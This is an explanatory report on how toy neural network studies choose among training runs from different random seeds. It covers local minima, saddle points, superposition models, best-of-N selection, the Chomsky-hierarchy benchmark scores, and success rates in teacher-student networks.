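# Seed selection and local minima in toy models: what the lowest-loss run can show

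## Toy models, derived optima and training runs

In neural network research, a toy model is a network small enough, trained on data simple enough, that a person can work out its best solution on paper or find it by exhaustive search. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. Large language models have billions of weights, while the smallest toy models have two. Researchers build networks this small so that they can check whether training produces the weights that a calculation gives as the best possible. The comparison is complicated by the fact that training the same toy model twice, from different random starting weights, can give two quite different results, and researchers often show only the better one.

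### Loss as a landscape

A network's loss is a number that measures its error, typically the squared difference between its outputs and the correct outputs, averaged over the data. Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the loss. At each step, it calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the steps.

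The loss of a network with two weights can be pictured as a landscape. One weight runs east to west, the other runs north to south, and the height of the ground is the loss. A training run starts somewhere on this landscape and goes downhill. The global minimum is the lowest ground anywhere, where the weights give the smallest possible loss. A spurious local minimum is the floor of a higher valley, where every small step leads up even though lower ground exists elsewhere. Each valley floor has a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which descent ends there.

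A loss with a single weight shows how the starting point affects the result. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* uses the function x·cos(πx), for x between −1 and 2. It has a shallow local minimum of −0.18 near x = −0.27 and a global minimum of −1.05 near x = 1.09, separated by a peak at x = 0.27. Descent in small steps from any point left of the peak ends in the shallow minimum, and further training doesn't change that. If starting points are drawn uniformly from the interval, about 58% of runs reach the global minimum.

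That 58% is a success rate, meaning the probability that one run reaches the global minimum under stated training conditions. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) define learnability as this probability in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*. They train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A student with at least as many units as its teacher can copy it exactly, so the lowest possible loss is known to be zero before training starts. They estimate the success rate by training many students from different random starts and measuring the fraction whose loss falls below 10⁻¹⁸.

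Descent can also become very slow near a saddle point, which is not a minimum. The surface is level there but rises in some directions and falls in others, as at the top of a mountain pass. The loss x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin. Suppose a run starts at x = 1 and y = 0.000001 with a learning rate of 0.01. Each step multiplies x by 0.98 and y by 1.02. After 200 steps the loss has dropped from 1 to about 0.0003, and for the next 300 steps it stays within 0.0005 of zero. Then y becomes large enough to lower the loss noticeably, and by step 700 the loss is below −1. Anyone who stopped the run at step 400 could easily mistake this plateau for a minimum.

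Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* that the same thing happens in a very small student network. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The teacher and student each have two such neurons, and the student starts from small weights. Both student neurons first turn towards the direction halfway between the two teacher neurons and approach a saddle point there. They later separate, each turning towards a different teacher neuron. When the teacher's directions are at most 90 degrees apart, every point with zero gradient and both student neurons nonzero is either a global minimum or a saddle, so training from typical starts slows on the plateau but eventually leaves it.

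A run can end above the lowest attainable loss because it is in a spurious minimum or because it ran out of steps on a plateau. The two cases can look alike from the loss curve alone, so this report uses the neutral term "stalled run" for both.

### Seeds and recipes

A seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices. In training, these choices are mainly the starting weights and the order or sampling of the data, but the seed does not always control both. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), it controls both in some experiments and only the starting weights in others. Either source of randomness is enough to make runs differ. For a language model with 300 million weights, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in the final loss of 0.0076 when only the starting weights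 vary, 0.0072 when only the data order varies, and 0.0082 when both vary.

A training recipe is everything about a run except its seed: the architecture, the optimizer, the learning rate, the number of steps and the distribution from which the starting weights come. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, give an unusually full recipe for a toy model. They draw starting weights by the Xavier method, which sets their spread according to the size of the layer, and make 50,000 updates with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Every update uses the whole data set. The learning rate rises to 0.001 over the first 2,500 steps and then falls to zero along a cosine curve. They think the number of updates, the use of the whole data set and the declining learning rate matter to their results. A success rate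 therefore means little without its recipe. In the one-weight landscape, for example, starting every run to the right of the ridge would raise the rate from 58% to 100% without changing the landscape.

### The ReLU output model

The best-known toy model in this literature comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. A feature in a real network might be a property of the input, such as "contains a dog", but in the toy model it is one entry of an input vector x with n entries.

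The network squeezes x into a shorter vector h with m entries and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns. Each column is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The transpose Wᵀ, the same grid turned on its side, reads the features back out, and the bias b adds a constant to each output before the ReLU. The loss is the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ says how much an error on feature i counts. Each feature is independently active with probability p, in which case its value is uniform between 0 and 1; otherwise it is zero. (Elhage and colleagues write S, for sparsity, where this notation has 1 − p.)

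When m is smaller than n, the columns of W cannot all be at right angles. In superposition, the network stores more than m features in overlapping directions, which causes some interference between them. The model is still widely used. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, describe squared error on data of this kind as the mainstream approach, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same network with equal importance for every feature.

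### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension, so W = [w₁, w₂] holds only two numbers. With no bias and both features given importance 1, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(w₁h) and ReLU(w₂h). Elhage and colleagues consider three "natural ways" to set the two numbers: [1, 0], which stores the first feature and ignores the second; [0, 1], which does the reverse; and [1, −1], the antipodal pair, which stores both in opposite directions.

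For [1, 0], h = x₁, so the first output is x₁, which is exactly right. The second output is always zero, so the squared error is x₂². The second feature is active with probability p, and the square of a number uniform on [0, 1] averages 1/3, so the expected loss is p/3. By symmetry, [0, 1] has the same expected loss.

For [1, −1], h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). What happens depends on which features are active:

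| Active features | Probability | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Only the first | p(1 − p) | (x₁, 0) | 0 |
| Only the second | p(1 − p) | (0, x₂) | 0 |
| Both, first larger | p²/2 | (x₁ − x₂, 0) | 2x₂² |
| Both, second larger | p²/2 | (0, x₂ − x₁) | 2x₁² |

The ReLU matters in the second and third rows. When only the first feature is active, the second output is negative before the ReLU, which sets it to zero, the correct value. Errors arise only when both features are active, and the squared error is then twice the square of the smaller value. The smaller of two independent uniform numbers exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t), and the mean of its square is ∫ 2t²(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The mean squared error when both features are active is therefore 1/3. This happens with probability p², so the expected loss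 is p²/3.

The loss from storing the pair is therefore exactly p times the loss from storing a single feature, so it is lower whenever p is below 1. When features are active 5% of the time, the loss is 0.0167 for one stored feature and 0.0008 for the pair.

Unequal importance moves the boundary. The pair's loss is then (I₁ + I₂)p²/6, while the lower of the other two candidates' losses is p/3 times the smaller importance. If one feature matters ten times as much as the other, the pair has the lowest loss only when p is below 2/11, or about 0.18. Elhage and colleagues varied importance and sparsity together and found an abrupt switch between ways of storing the features, both in the calculated losses and in networks they trained.

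### How far the calculation reaches

The derived optimum of this small problem, meaning the configuration calculated to have the lowest loss, is [1, −1]. The calculation covered only three configurations with round-number weights, not the whole plane of possible weights. If the weights stay equal and opposite but their square, s, can vary, the loss at p = 0.5 is lowest at s = 1.1, where it is 0.0813, compared with 0.0833 at s = 1. A well-trained network should therefore land near [1, −1] but not exactly on it. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the bias-free case exactly and found a type of solution that is not among the three candidates.

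The optimum also depends on the set-up. A network with a bias can ignore the second feature and output that feature's average value, p/2, instead of zero. This lowers the loss from ignoring it to p/3 − p²/4, so the antipodal pair with zero bias has the lower loss only for p below 4/7. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version without a bias in which an active feature always has the value 1. Two active features then cancel completely, the losses become p for one stored feature and 2p² for the pair, and the boundary is at p = 1/2. These results don't contradict each other, because each optimum is derived for a particular data distribution, network and list of candidates.

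### Which weights are best, and where training ends

The calculation did not involve a learning rate, a seed or a number of steps. The loss landscape determines which configuration has the lowest loss, whether or not anyone trains the network. Where training ends also depends on the recipe, and because the seed varies, the result is a distribution of endpoints across runs. Sandbrink and colleagues point out that, in general, a network that can express a function may still fail to reach it by gradient descent.

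The questions of which weights training reaches and which weights are best are easy to confuse, because papers on toy models often answer both with similar-looking diagrams. Shi and colleagues note that the diagrams Elhage and colleagues drew from trained networks show the weights training reached, while the analytical diagrams compare selected candidates. Neither kind of diagram establishes by itself what the best weights are.

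A training run can end well above the derived optimum even in a toy model. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied six features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active at a time. They proved that the gradient of the loss is zero where five features form a regular pentagon and the sixth is not stored, and also where all six form a hexagon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and the hexagon 0.0482, so a run that stops at the pentagon has a 43% higher loss. In training, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly as the arrangement changed. The calculated losses do not show how many runs reach the hexagon.

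Researchers commonly derive the optimum on paper, train N copies of the network under one recipe with different seeds, keep the copy with the lowest loss, and compare its weights with the derived optimum. The comparison has to allow for symmetries, since [−1, 1] gives exactly the same outputs as [1, −1]. Keeping the lowest-loss copy is called lowest-loss selection, or best-of-N. Elhage and colleagues used it for networks with a two-dimensional hidden space, which they found much harder to optimize than networks with three dimensions.

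## How published toy-model studies choose which runs to show

Elhage and colleagues selected the lowest-loss run in only some of their experiments. They state a selection rule for three experiments, discarding one run in ten in one and 999 in a thousand in another. The choice of rule mostly depended on how hard the network was to train, and the hardest networks to train were often the ones small enough to draw.

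### Ten runs, several runs, a thousand runs

The phase diagrams use the least selective rule for choosing runs. Each diagram is a grid with feature sparsity along one axis and the importance of the second feature, from 0.1 to 10, along the other. The colour at each point shows whether the network ignores the second feature, gives it a dimension of its own or stores it in superposition. To reduce noise, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine.

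They compared this diagram with the losses they had calculated on paper, so the comparison uses nearly all the runs, which counts in its favour. Dropping the worst of ten runs can hide one stalled run per point, but not four or five. If most runs had ended somewhere other than the calculated optimum, the average would have shown it.

Averaging runs can blur a diagram. The trained diagram is blurry around the point where its three regions meet, and Tom McGrath's exact solution of the bias-free case gives one reason: the best weights there change smoothly with sparsity. But McGrath also found settings with two separate minima, and noted that the global minimum can have a much smaller basin of attraction than a local one. In those settings, an average over nine runs would mix the two configurations or mostly show the worse one. The diagram alone doesn't show whether the best weights change smoothly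 or some runs reached a worse minimum.

The comparison on paper was also incomplete, because it omitted a solution that McGrath found. In this solution, both weights are near 0.71, so the network stores the sum of the two features. If both features are always active and equally important, its expected loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for each of the three candidates that Elhage and colleagues considered. They replied that they hadn't realized this could be a solution when the features are uncorrelated.

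Elhage and colleagues used a different selection rule for their experiment with five features in two dimensions. These networks are hard to optimize, so to get clean results they fitted each one several times, though they don't say how many, and took the solution with the lowest loss. When every feature was active 5% of the time, the features formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rare enough, the pentagon changed to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature at zero.

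Elhage and colleagues also kept the rejected runs and plotted their losses. Pentagons still turn up among the suboptimal runs after antipodal pairs become the better arrangement, so readers can follow the pentagon's loss past the point where the pairs' loss falls below it. The two loss curves cross there, which is how the researchers confirmed that the switch is abrupt. If they had published only the lowest-loss runs, readers would have seen just the lower of the two curves at each point.

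The strictest rule applies to a different network, the ReLU hidden layer model. It has a second ReLU, applied to the short vector in the middle:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The extra ReLU makes the individual entries of h meaningful, so each entry counts as a neuron and each row of W lists the features that neuron responds to. To study when a neuron responds to one feature and when it responds to several, Elhage and colleagues used ten features and five neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. For each sparsity level shown, they trained 1000 networks and plotted the one with the lowest loss.

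*Toy Models of Superposition* shows only the lowest-loss run out of 1,000 because such small models were harder to optimize and because the lowest-loss solutions reveal "even more structure" in how features line up with neurons. Its only comment on the other 999 runs is that the typical solutions are "often similar" to the ones shown, and it doesn't specify how often or how similar.

No closed-form optimum was available for this network, so Elhage and colleagues used the best of 1000 runs in its place and called it "the optimal solution". Strictly, it is the lowest-loss solution anyone had found, and another run might have gone lower. They observed that the same configuration has the lowest loss over whole ranges of sparsity. This makes a missed better solution less likely, since separate batches of 1000 runs would each have to miss it, but one with a very small basin could still exist.

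Elhage and colleagues selected runs more strictly when they had no calculation to compare with, which is the opposite of what one might fear. They averaged nine runs out of ten when they had a calculation, but kept only one in a thousand when they had no calculated optimum. The thousand-run pictures are better read as a search for the optimum than as a test of whether training finds it.

Replications don't show how common the pictured solutions are. Marius Hobbhahn repeated all the experiments with the ReLU hidden layer model and reported identical findings, which is good evidence against a bug. But repeating a best-of-1000 search tends to recover the same lowest-loss solution, whether it appears in half of the runs or in one per cent of them.

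Elhage and colleagues also chose some runs for illustration and presented them as examples of what can happen. To show how features jump between arrangements during training, they picked a network in which all the features end up in antipodal pairs. For another network, with six features in three dimensions, they drew one path through training and said it appeared to be one of a few.

### Training loss and test loss

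Henighan and colleagues returned to the ReLU output model a few months later, but trained it on small, fixed data sets instead of an endless supply of new examples. With few examples, the network memorizes them, and the hidden vectors of the examples, rather than those of the features, form a regular polygon. With many examples, it stores five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignores the rest. Henighan and colleagues chose two hidden dimensions so that they could draw these shapes.

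One toy-model study reports that in "some experiments" the researchers trained several networks with different starting weights and kept the one with the lowest training loss, to avoid local minima. It doesn't specify which experiments or how many networks, so a reader can't tell whether a clean polygon came from the only run or the best of twenty.

For the test loss, which is the loss on examples the network has not seen, Henighan and colleagues instead trained four networks for each data set size and averaged the results. Each network had a different random set of training examples. Some sets are easier to memorize than others, and they wanted to be sure that their result wasn't a fluke.

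The average matters here because the study found double descent, in which the test loss first gets worse and then better as the data set grows. Keeping only the network with the lowest test loss at each data set size would have lowered the peak in test loss that the study was reporting.

They also say that sensitivity to local minima was "greatly reduced" in networks with more than three hidden dimensions, so selection matters less there. When they varied the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the length of training, they switched to networks with four hidden dimensions, which are much less prone to optimization failures and so gave them more confidence in the results. Two-dimensional networks are easier to plot, so the need for selection comes partly from wanting to show the weights in a figure.

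Chris Olah and Tom Henighan describe the failures in a short note published with the paper. Occasionally the points did not settle on one circle. Olah and Henighan believe that training in these runs stalled with the points on two circles of different radii that had not merged. They give no indication of how often this happened beyond the word "occasionally".

Choosing among seeds doesn't remove differences between training recipes, which can be larger than differences between seeds. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated Henighan and colleagues' two-dimensional experiment and found the same three regimes: memorization, a messy middle and feature learning. But his test losses in the middle regime went as high as 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original, and his networks started to learn features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Repeated runs gave the same discrepancies,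 so an unlucky seed doesn't explain them. Henighan and colleagues suspected an unidentified difference in the training settings. In their author contributions, they write that producing the behaviour took "careful tuning of hyperparameters". Such tuning is also a form of selection, made among recipes before anyone compares seeds.

### Best scores on formal languages

Researchers who train networks on small symbolic tasks face the same choice. *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models* (2018) reported that a trained network's ability to generalize depends heavily on its random seed, which in those experiments set both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If a network generalizes with some seeds but not others, researchers have to decide which result to count as its score.

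In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues chose the best run. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two binary numbers. As with the toy models, a person can write down solutions to these tasks. For example, a program can reverse a string by putting its symbols on a stack one by one and then taking them off. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory a program needs to solve them. Regular tasks need only a fixed number of internal states, context-free tasks also need a stack, and context-sensitive tasks need a tape on which the program can read and write anywhere.

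Delétang and colleagues tested whether neural networks fit the ranking in the Chomsky hierarchy. They trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. A network's score was its average accuracy on the longer strings, and a task counted as solved at 90% or more. They used ten seeds and three learning rates and scored each architecture by its best run, because they considered that a better sign than the mean of whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. They put the averages and standard deviations in an appendix.

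Elhage and colleagues and Henighan and colleagues picked the runs with the lowest training loss, whereas Delétang and colleagues picked runs by the same test score they reported. They had little choice, since nearly all their networks came close to the best possible performance on the training strings. Training loss would hardly have distinguished a network that had learned the algorithm from one that had learned something that works only on strings of up to 40 symbols.

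Delétang and colleagues also took the maximum over unequal numbers of runs. The plain recurrent network (RNN), which reads a string one symbol at a time, had 30 runs per task. The LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory cell, and the Stack-RNN, which has a stack attached, also had 30 each. The transformer, the architecture behind large language models, had 150 because they also tried five ways of encoding position. The Tape-RNN had 180 because they varied the number of tapes and the number of extra computation steps. More runs make a high maximum more likely, regardless of how good the architecture is.

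Setting the maximum scores beside the averages in the appendix shows how much the choice matters:

| Architecture | Runs per task | Tasks solved by the best run | Tasks solved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| LSTM | 30 | 5 | 4 |
| Stack-RNN | 30 | 7 | 6 |
| Tape-RNN | 180 | 11 | 6 |
| Transformer | 150 | 2 | 0 |

Reporting the best run instead of the average makes little difference for three of the five architectures, but a large difference for the Tape-RNN. Its best run scored 100% on binary addition, while its average was 74%. On finding a missing symbol in a duplicated string, its best run scored 100% and its average was 66%. Its best runs solved four context-sensitive tasks, but its average score was high enough to count as solving only one of them, at exactly 90.0%. On sorting, the transformer's best score was 91.9% and its average was 35.7%, compared with 20% for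 guessing.

Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that few tasks above the regular level can be solved on average, but say that "the hierarchy still persists". That seems fair as a claim about the order of the architectures, since the Tape-RNN averages 74% on binary addition, well above the 55% of the next best architecture. They are less careful about the regular tasks. They say every architecture except the transformer solves these perfectly for all seeds, but in their own table the RNN averages 95.5% on one of them and the LSTM 90.0% on another.

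The appendix also includes a comparison in which maximum and average scores lead to different conclusions. Delétang and colleagues compared the Stack-RNN with a Stack-LSTM, which attaches the same stack to an LSTM. They judged the two roughly equal by maximum score, and both reached 100% on a task that consists of carrying out stack operations. On that task, the Stack-RNN averaged 94% and the Stack-LSTM 66%. They concluded that training is less stable for the Stack-LSTM.

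Delétang and colleagues report the maximum score across runs, which suits a claim of possibility because one successful run is enough to show that training can find the algorithm. The maximum also makes failures more informative. The transformer's best score on reversing a string was 62% over 150 attempts, which is a stronger negative result than a low average. Even so, they say that a failure shows only that their training did not find weights that solve the task, and that they can't guarantee none exist.

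### Averages, single runs and success counts

Not all recent toy-model studies select the best run. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) starts from the architecture of Elhage and colleagues, with 50 inputs, and compares training with a theorem about the trade-off between judging how similar two inputs are and telling them apart. The researchers trained the network to convergence ten times, averaged both measures at every stage of training and plotted the average path against the theorem's curves. However, if the runs split into two groups, the average may be a path that no network took.

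*Emergent phases of superposition* uses a single seed for most settings. To justify this, Guo, Liu and Gore repeated several settings with ten seeds and found that the spread in the loss and in the fraction of features represented was too small to see in their figures. Their main experiments have 10,000 features, and both quantities are averages over all of them, so it isn't surprising that they vary little between seeds. The check is a good reason to trust those averages, but it doesn't show that the ten runs reached the global minimum, because all ten could stop at the same higher loss.

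Selecting the lowest-loss run would not have improved that paper's comparison with theory. In wide networks, ordinary runs already had a slightly lower loss than predicted, so the predicted value can't be the global minimum, and a best-of-N search would only have widened the gap. The prediction is an approximation that treats the interference between features as if it followed a bell curve, whereas training produced a lopsided distribution that adds less to the loss.

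Runs with similar averages can still have different weights. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) shows pairs of toy models side by side that differ only in their seed. Each model had 64 features to store in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two models in each pair stored partly different features, with the least overlap at 8 neurons, and arranged the features they shared differently across their neurons. Showing only the lower-loss model from each pair would have hidden these differences.

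Sandbrink and colleagues kept every run. They trained 50 students for each teacher network, counted the successes, and sorted the failures by whether any of the student's neurons had drifted so far that all the data lay on one side of the point where its ReLU switches on. They were studying the stalled runs, and they didn't need a best run to estimate the lowest possible loss because that loss is zero.

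*Learning Inspiral-Merger-Ringdown Waveforms from a Post-Newtonian Baseline* (2026), a study from outside this literature, uses a simple rule to choose among seeds, which is to take the model with the middle error. The researchers trained a compact model of gravitational-wave signals with five seeds fixed in advance, and the median errors were 3.76, 3.93, 3.83, 4.33 and 3.50 × 10⁻⁵. They adopted the third model, whose error is the median of the five, although the fifth had an error about 9% lower. Within each run they kept the best checkpoint, so they selected over training time but not over seeds. Anyone who retrains the model with a new seed has roughly an even chance of doing at least as well as the published version.

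### The rules side by side

| Study | Runs | Rule | Reason or purpose | Account of the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, phase diagram | 10 per point | Drop the highest loss, average the rest | Reduce noise | None for the dropped run |
| Elhage and colleagues, five features in two dimensions | Several, number not given | Keep the lowest loss | Hard to optimize; clean results | Suboptimal solutions plotted |
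| Elhage and colleagues, ReLU hidden layer | 1000 per panel | Keep the lowest loss | Hard to optimize; shows more structure | Typical solutions "often similar" |
| Henighan and colleagues, some experiments | Several, number not given | Keep the lowest training loss | Avoid local minima | Short note on failures in two dimensions |
| Henighan and colleagues, test loss | 4 per setting | Average | Rule out a fluke | All four in the average |
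| Delétang and colleagues | 30 to 180 per task | Keep the highest test score | Show whether the architecture can learn the algorithm at all | Averages and standard deviations in an appendix |
| *Bound by semanticity* | 10 | Average | Compare the path of training with a theorem | All ten in the average |
| *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* | 2 per size | Show both | Compare features across seeds | Both shown |
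| *Emergent phases of superposition* | 1 for most settings, 10 for several | No selection | Spread between seeds too small to see | Spread plotted for the ten-seed check |
| Sandbrink and colleagues | 50 per teacher | Count the successes | Estimate the success rate | Failures sorted by type |
| *Learning Inspiral-Merger-Ringdown Waveforms from a Post-Newtonian Baseline* | 5 | Keep the median | Measure dependence on the seed | All five errors listed |

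For the three experiments that kept the lowest-loss run, neither paper states how many other runs came close to that loss. The nearest thing to a count is Elhage and colleagues' scatter plot of suboptimal solutions. For the thousand-run panels, the only indication of frequency is the word "often".

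## Why small networks stop short of the lowest loss

A toy model is small enough that one can inspect every unit of a stalled run to see what went wrong. Sometimes two neurons have converged to the same target, or a neuron has drifted to where the training data no longer changes its weights. In superposition models, the features can form a polygon with a missing corner.

### Two neurons on one target

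The clearest example has two student neurons copying two teacher neurons. In the networks that Sandbrink and colleagues study, each neuron computes ReLU(w·x + b), where w is its direction and b its bias. The network multiplies each neuron's result by a readout weight a, sums over the neurons and adds an outer bias. To make the landscape small enough to draw, they assume unlimited Gaussian data, two inputs, no biases, and readout weights that are always at their best values for the current directions. The loss then depends only on two angles, the directions of the two student neurons.

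Suppose the teacher neurons point at 0° and 90° and have readouts of −1 and +1, so the target is ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁). Sandbrink and colleagues started students from a grid of angles. Many reached zero loss, but others stopped with both student neurons aligned to the same teacher neuron, leaving the other unmatched.

The alignment is loose. Evaluating their loss formula gives one such local minimum with student neurons at about 125° and 165°, both on the far side of the teacher neuron at 90°. The loss there is about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for a student that always outputs zero. The neuron at 125° has a positive readout and provides most of the approximation to the 90° teacher neuron. The neuron at 165° has a smaller, negative readout and corrects the first one's errors.

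The neuron at 165° has the right sign to match the teacher neuron at 0°, but it can't get there without raising the loss. Turning the long way round, through 180° and 270°, raises the loss slightly at first. Turning the short way also raises it, because the neuron has to pass the other student neuron. Since the readouts always take their best values, the two neurons then exchange roles and return to the same local minimum.

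Sandbrink and colleagues varied the angle between the teacher neurons in 16 steps up to 180° and found stuck runs at every angle. These runs stayed stuck even when the biases were allowed to change slowly. But when both teacher readouts were positive, every run reached the global minimum. This agrees with the two-neuron proof by Li and colleagues, in which the students pause at a saddle point but typically get past it.

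The result for positive readouts depends on the idealized conditions. With a finite data set and ordinary training, teachers whose readouts had the same sign were slightly harder to match than teachers with opposite signs. Something else must be stopping those runs. (The paper contradicts itself on how the angle between the teacher neurons affects success in ordinary training, so that question is best left open.)

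### Neurons that leave the data

A ReLU neuron switches on at a boundary in the input space. The neuron's kink, k = −b/‖w‖, is the distance of this boundary from the origin, measured along the neuron's direction. The neuron is useful only if some data points lie on each side of the boundary. If all the data lie on the side where it is off, the neuron is dead. It outputs zero for every example, so its gradient is zero and it never changes again. If all the data lie on the side where it is on, the neuron is linear and can't add a bend to the function. Sandbrink and colleagues call both cases out-of-bounds minima, and use "interior minima" for failures in which every neuron has data on both sides.

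One neuron with one input is enough to show how a neuron dies. Let the teacher be ReLU(x) and the student a·ReLU(wx + b), starting at a = −0.1, w = 0.1 and b = 0. The student's output is negative where the target is positive. Gradient descent reduces this error by simultaneously moving the readout a towards zero, shrinking w, and lowering b so that the neuron is on for fewer examples. As b falls, the kink moves right until it passes the largest data point, which is usually a little below 4 for 10,000 Gaussian points. The student then outputs zero on every data point and stays that way.

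The readout moves towards zero during this process but can't become positive. Multiplying the readout by some factor changes the output exactly as much as multiplying w and b by that factor, so under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), a² − ‖w‖² − b² stays constant. It starts at 0.01 − 0.01 − 0 = 0, so the readout could reach zero only if w and b also reached zero, which never happens in finite time. The same is true of any student neuron that starts this way with the wrong sign.

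This matches what Sandbrink and colleagues found when they started single-neuron students with ‖w‖ = 0.1 and a readout of 0.1 or −0.1. No student whose readout had the wrong sign succeeded, whatever its starting direction. Students with the right sign succeeded more often when they started closer to the teacher's direction. Those that started too far away turned further from the teacher and went out of bounds.

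With unlimited Gaussian data and instant readouts, the single-neuron landscape has no spurious minima. If a student starts in a bad direction, its kink moves far out and then returns, because some examples always lie beyond the kink and supply a gradient. A real data set is finite, so a neuron whose kink moves past the last point gets no gradient and stays dead.

A linear neuron still receives a gradient, so it may return, depending on the remaining error and the sign of its readout. With the wrong sign, the gradient pushes it further out, and the network is in a true local minimum.

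### Three sets of teachers

To find out how much the teacher matters, Sandbrink and colleagues drew teachers from three distributions:

- Maximally dissimilar teachers have neurons that point in directions as different as possible. Half the readouts are +1 and half are −1.
- Standard teachers have normally distributed weights and no biases, as in much of the theoretical literature.
- Minimally dissimilar teachers have neurons that all point within 22.5° of a common direction. All readouts are +1, and the biases are evenly spaced between −0.5 and 0.5.

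They gave every student as many neurons as its teacher, trained on 10,000 Gaussian points and started 1,500 runs in each setting. These are the success rates for ReLU networks:

| Teacher neurons | Inputs | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 16 | 2 | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 54% |
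| 4 | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| 4 | 16 | 73% | 63% | 48% |

With eight teacher neurons, the success rate ranges from 8% to 50% depending only on the choice of teacher. The task gets harder with more neurons and mostly easier with more inputs. The three distributions rank in nearly the same order with softplus and tanh, two smoother activation functions. The rates are also reproducible. Repeating the experiment with four neurons and two inputs changed the rate for each distribution by less than half a percentage point.

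The row for 16 neurons is much less reliable because only about 270 to 300 of the 1,500 runs in each cell finished within the time limit and produced a result. The percentages leave out the rest, so the true rates could be quite different if difficult runs take longer. This is also the only row in which standard teachers beat maximally dissimilar ones.

The results suggest that varied teacher neurons are easier to copy than similar ones, even though students could first learn the direction that similar neurons share and then separate. Randomly initialized student neurons point in varied directions and have varied signs, so each neuron in a varied teacher is more likely to have a suitable student neuron nearby.

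Both failures from the small examples, out-of-bounds neurons and interior minima, reappear in the larger networks. Students of maximally dissimilar teachers had fewer out-of-bounds neurons than the others but ended in interior minima more often. To separate the effect of direction from that of sign, Sandbrink and colleagues gave the maximally dissimilar teachers readouts of a single sign and the minimally dissimilar teachers readouts of mixed signs. Both new sets were nearly as hard as the original minimally dissimilar teachers. The single-sign set drove neurons out of bounds, while the mixed-sign set led to interior minima. A high success rate required both varied directions and varied signs.

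The overlap between each student and its teacher before training predicted better than chance which runs would reach the global minimum and which would go out of bounds. It did no better than chance at predicting which runs would end in interior minima. A researcher could therefore use overlap to screen out some of the seeds that would go out of bounds, but not those that would end in interior minima.

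### Faster readouts, slower biases

If a neuron dies because its bias moves before its readout has changed sign, speeding up the readout and slowing down the bias should prevent some of these deaths. Sandbrink and colleagues tested this and found that success rates rose substantially for all three sets of teachers, while the number of out-of-bounds neurons fell. The opposite change, with faster inner biases, lowered success rates and increased the number of out-of-bounds neurons.

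The single-neuron example shows why this works. With separate learning rates ηₐ, η_w and η_b, the constant quantity becomes a²/ηₐ − ‖w‖²/η_w − b²/η_b. If the readout learns ten times faster and the bias ten times slower, this quantity starts at 0.001 − 0.01 = −0.009 instead of zero. The readout can then pass through zero while w is still nonzero, so training has a chance to correct a neuron with the wrong sign.

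Replacing gradient flow with Adam, which is closely related to AdamW, did not raise the success rate. Using Adam, the usual default for toy models, is therefore no reason to assume that a run avoided these failures.

### A polygon with a missing corner

Superposition models have no teacher, but they can stall in a similar way. For six features in two dimensions, with one active at a time, Chen and colleagues found 18 families of points with zero gradient, including the pentagon and hexagon described earlier. Most are variants of a square. The ones with the lowest loss are:

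| Arrangement | Sixth feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (5) | Output is always zero | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with positive bias (5+) | Output is always 1/12 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon (6) | Stored | 0.04819 |

Most of the pentagon's loss, about 0.056, comes from not storing the sixth feature. The 5+ variant reduces this part by always outputting the feature's average value, 1/12. The hexagon stores all six features but has more interference between them.

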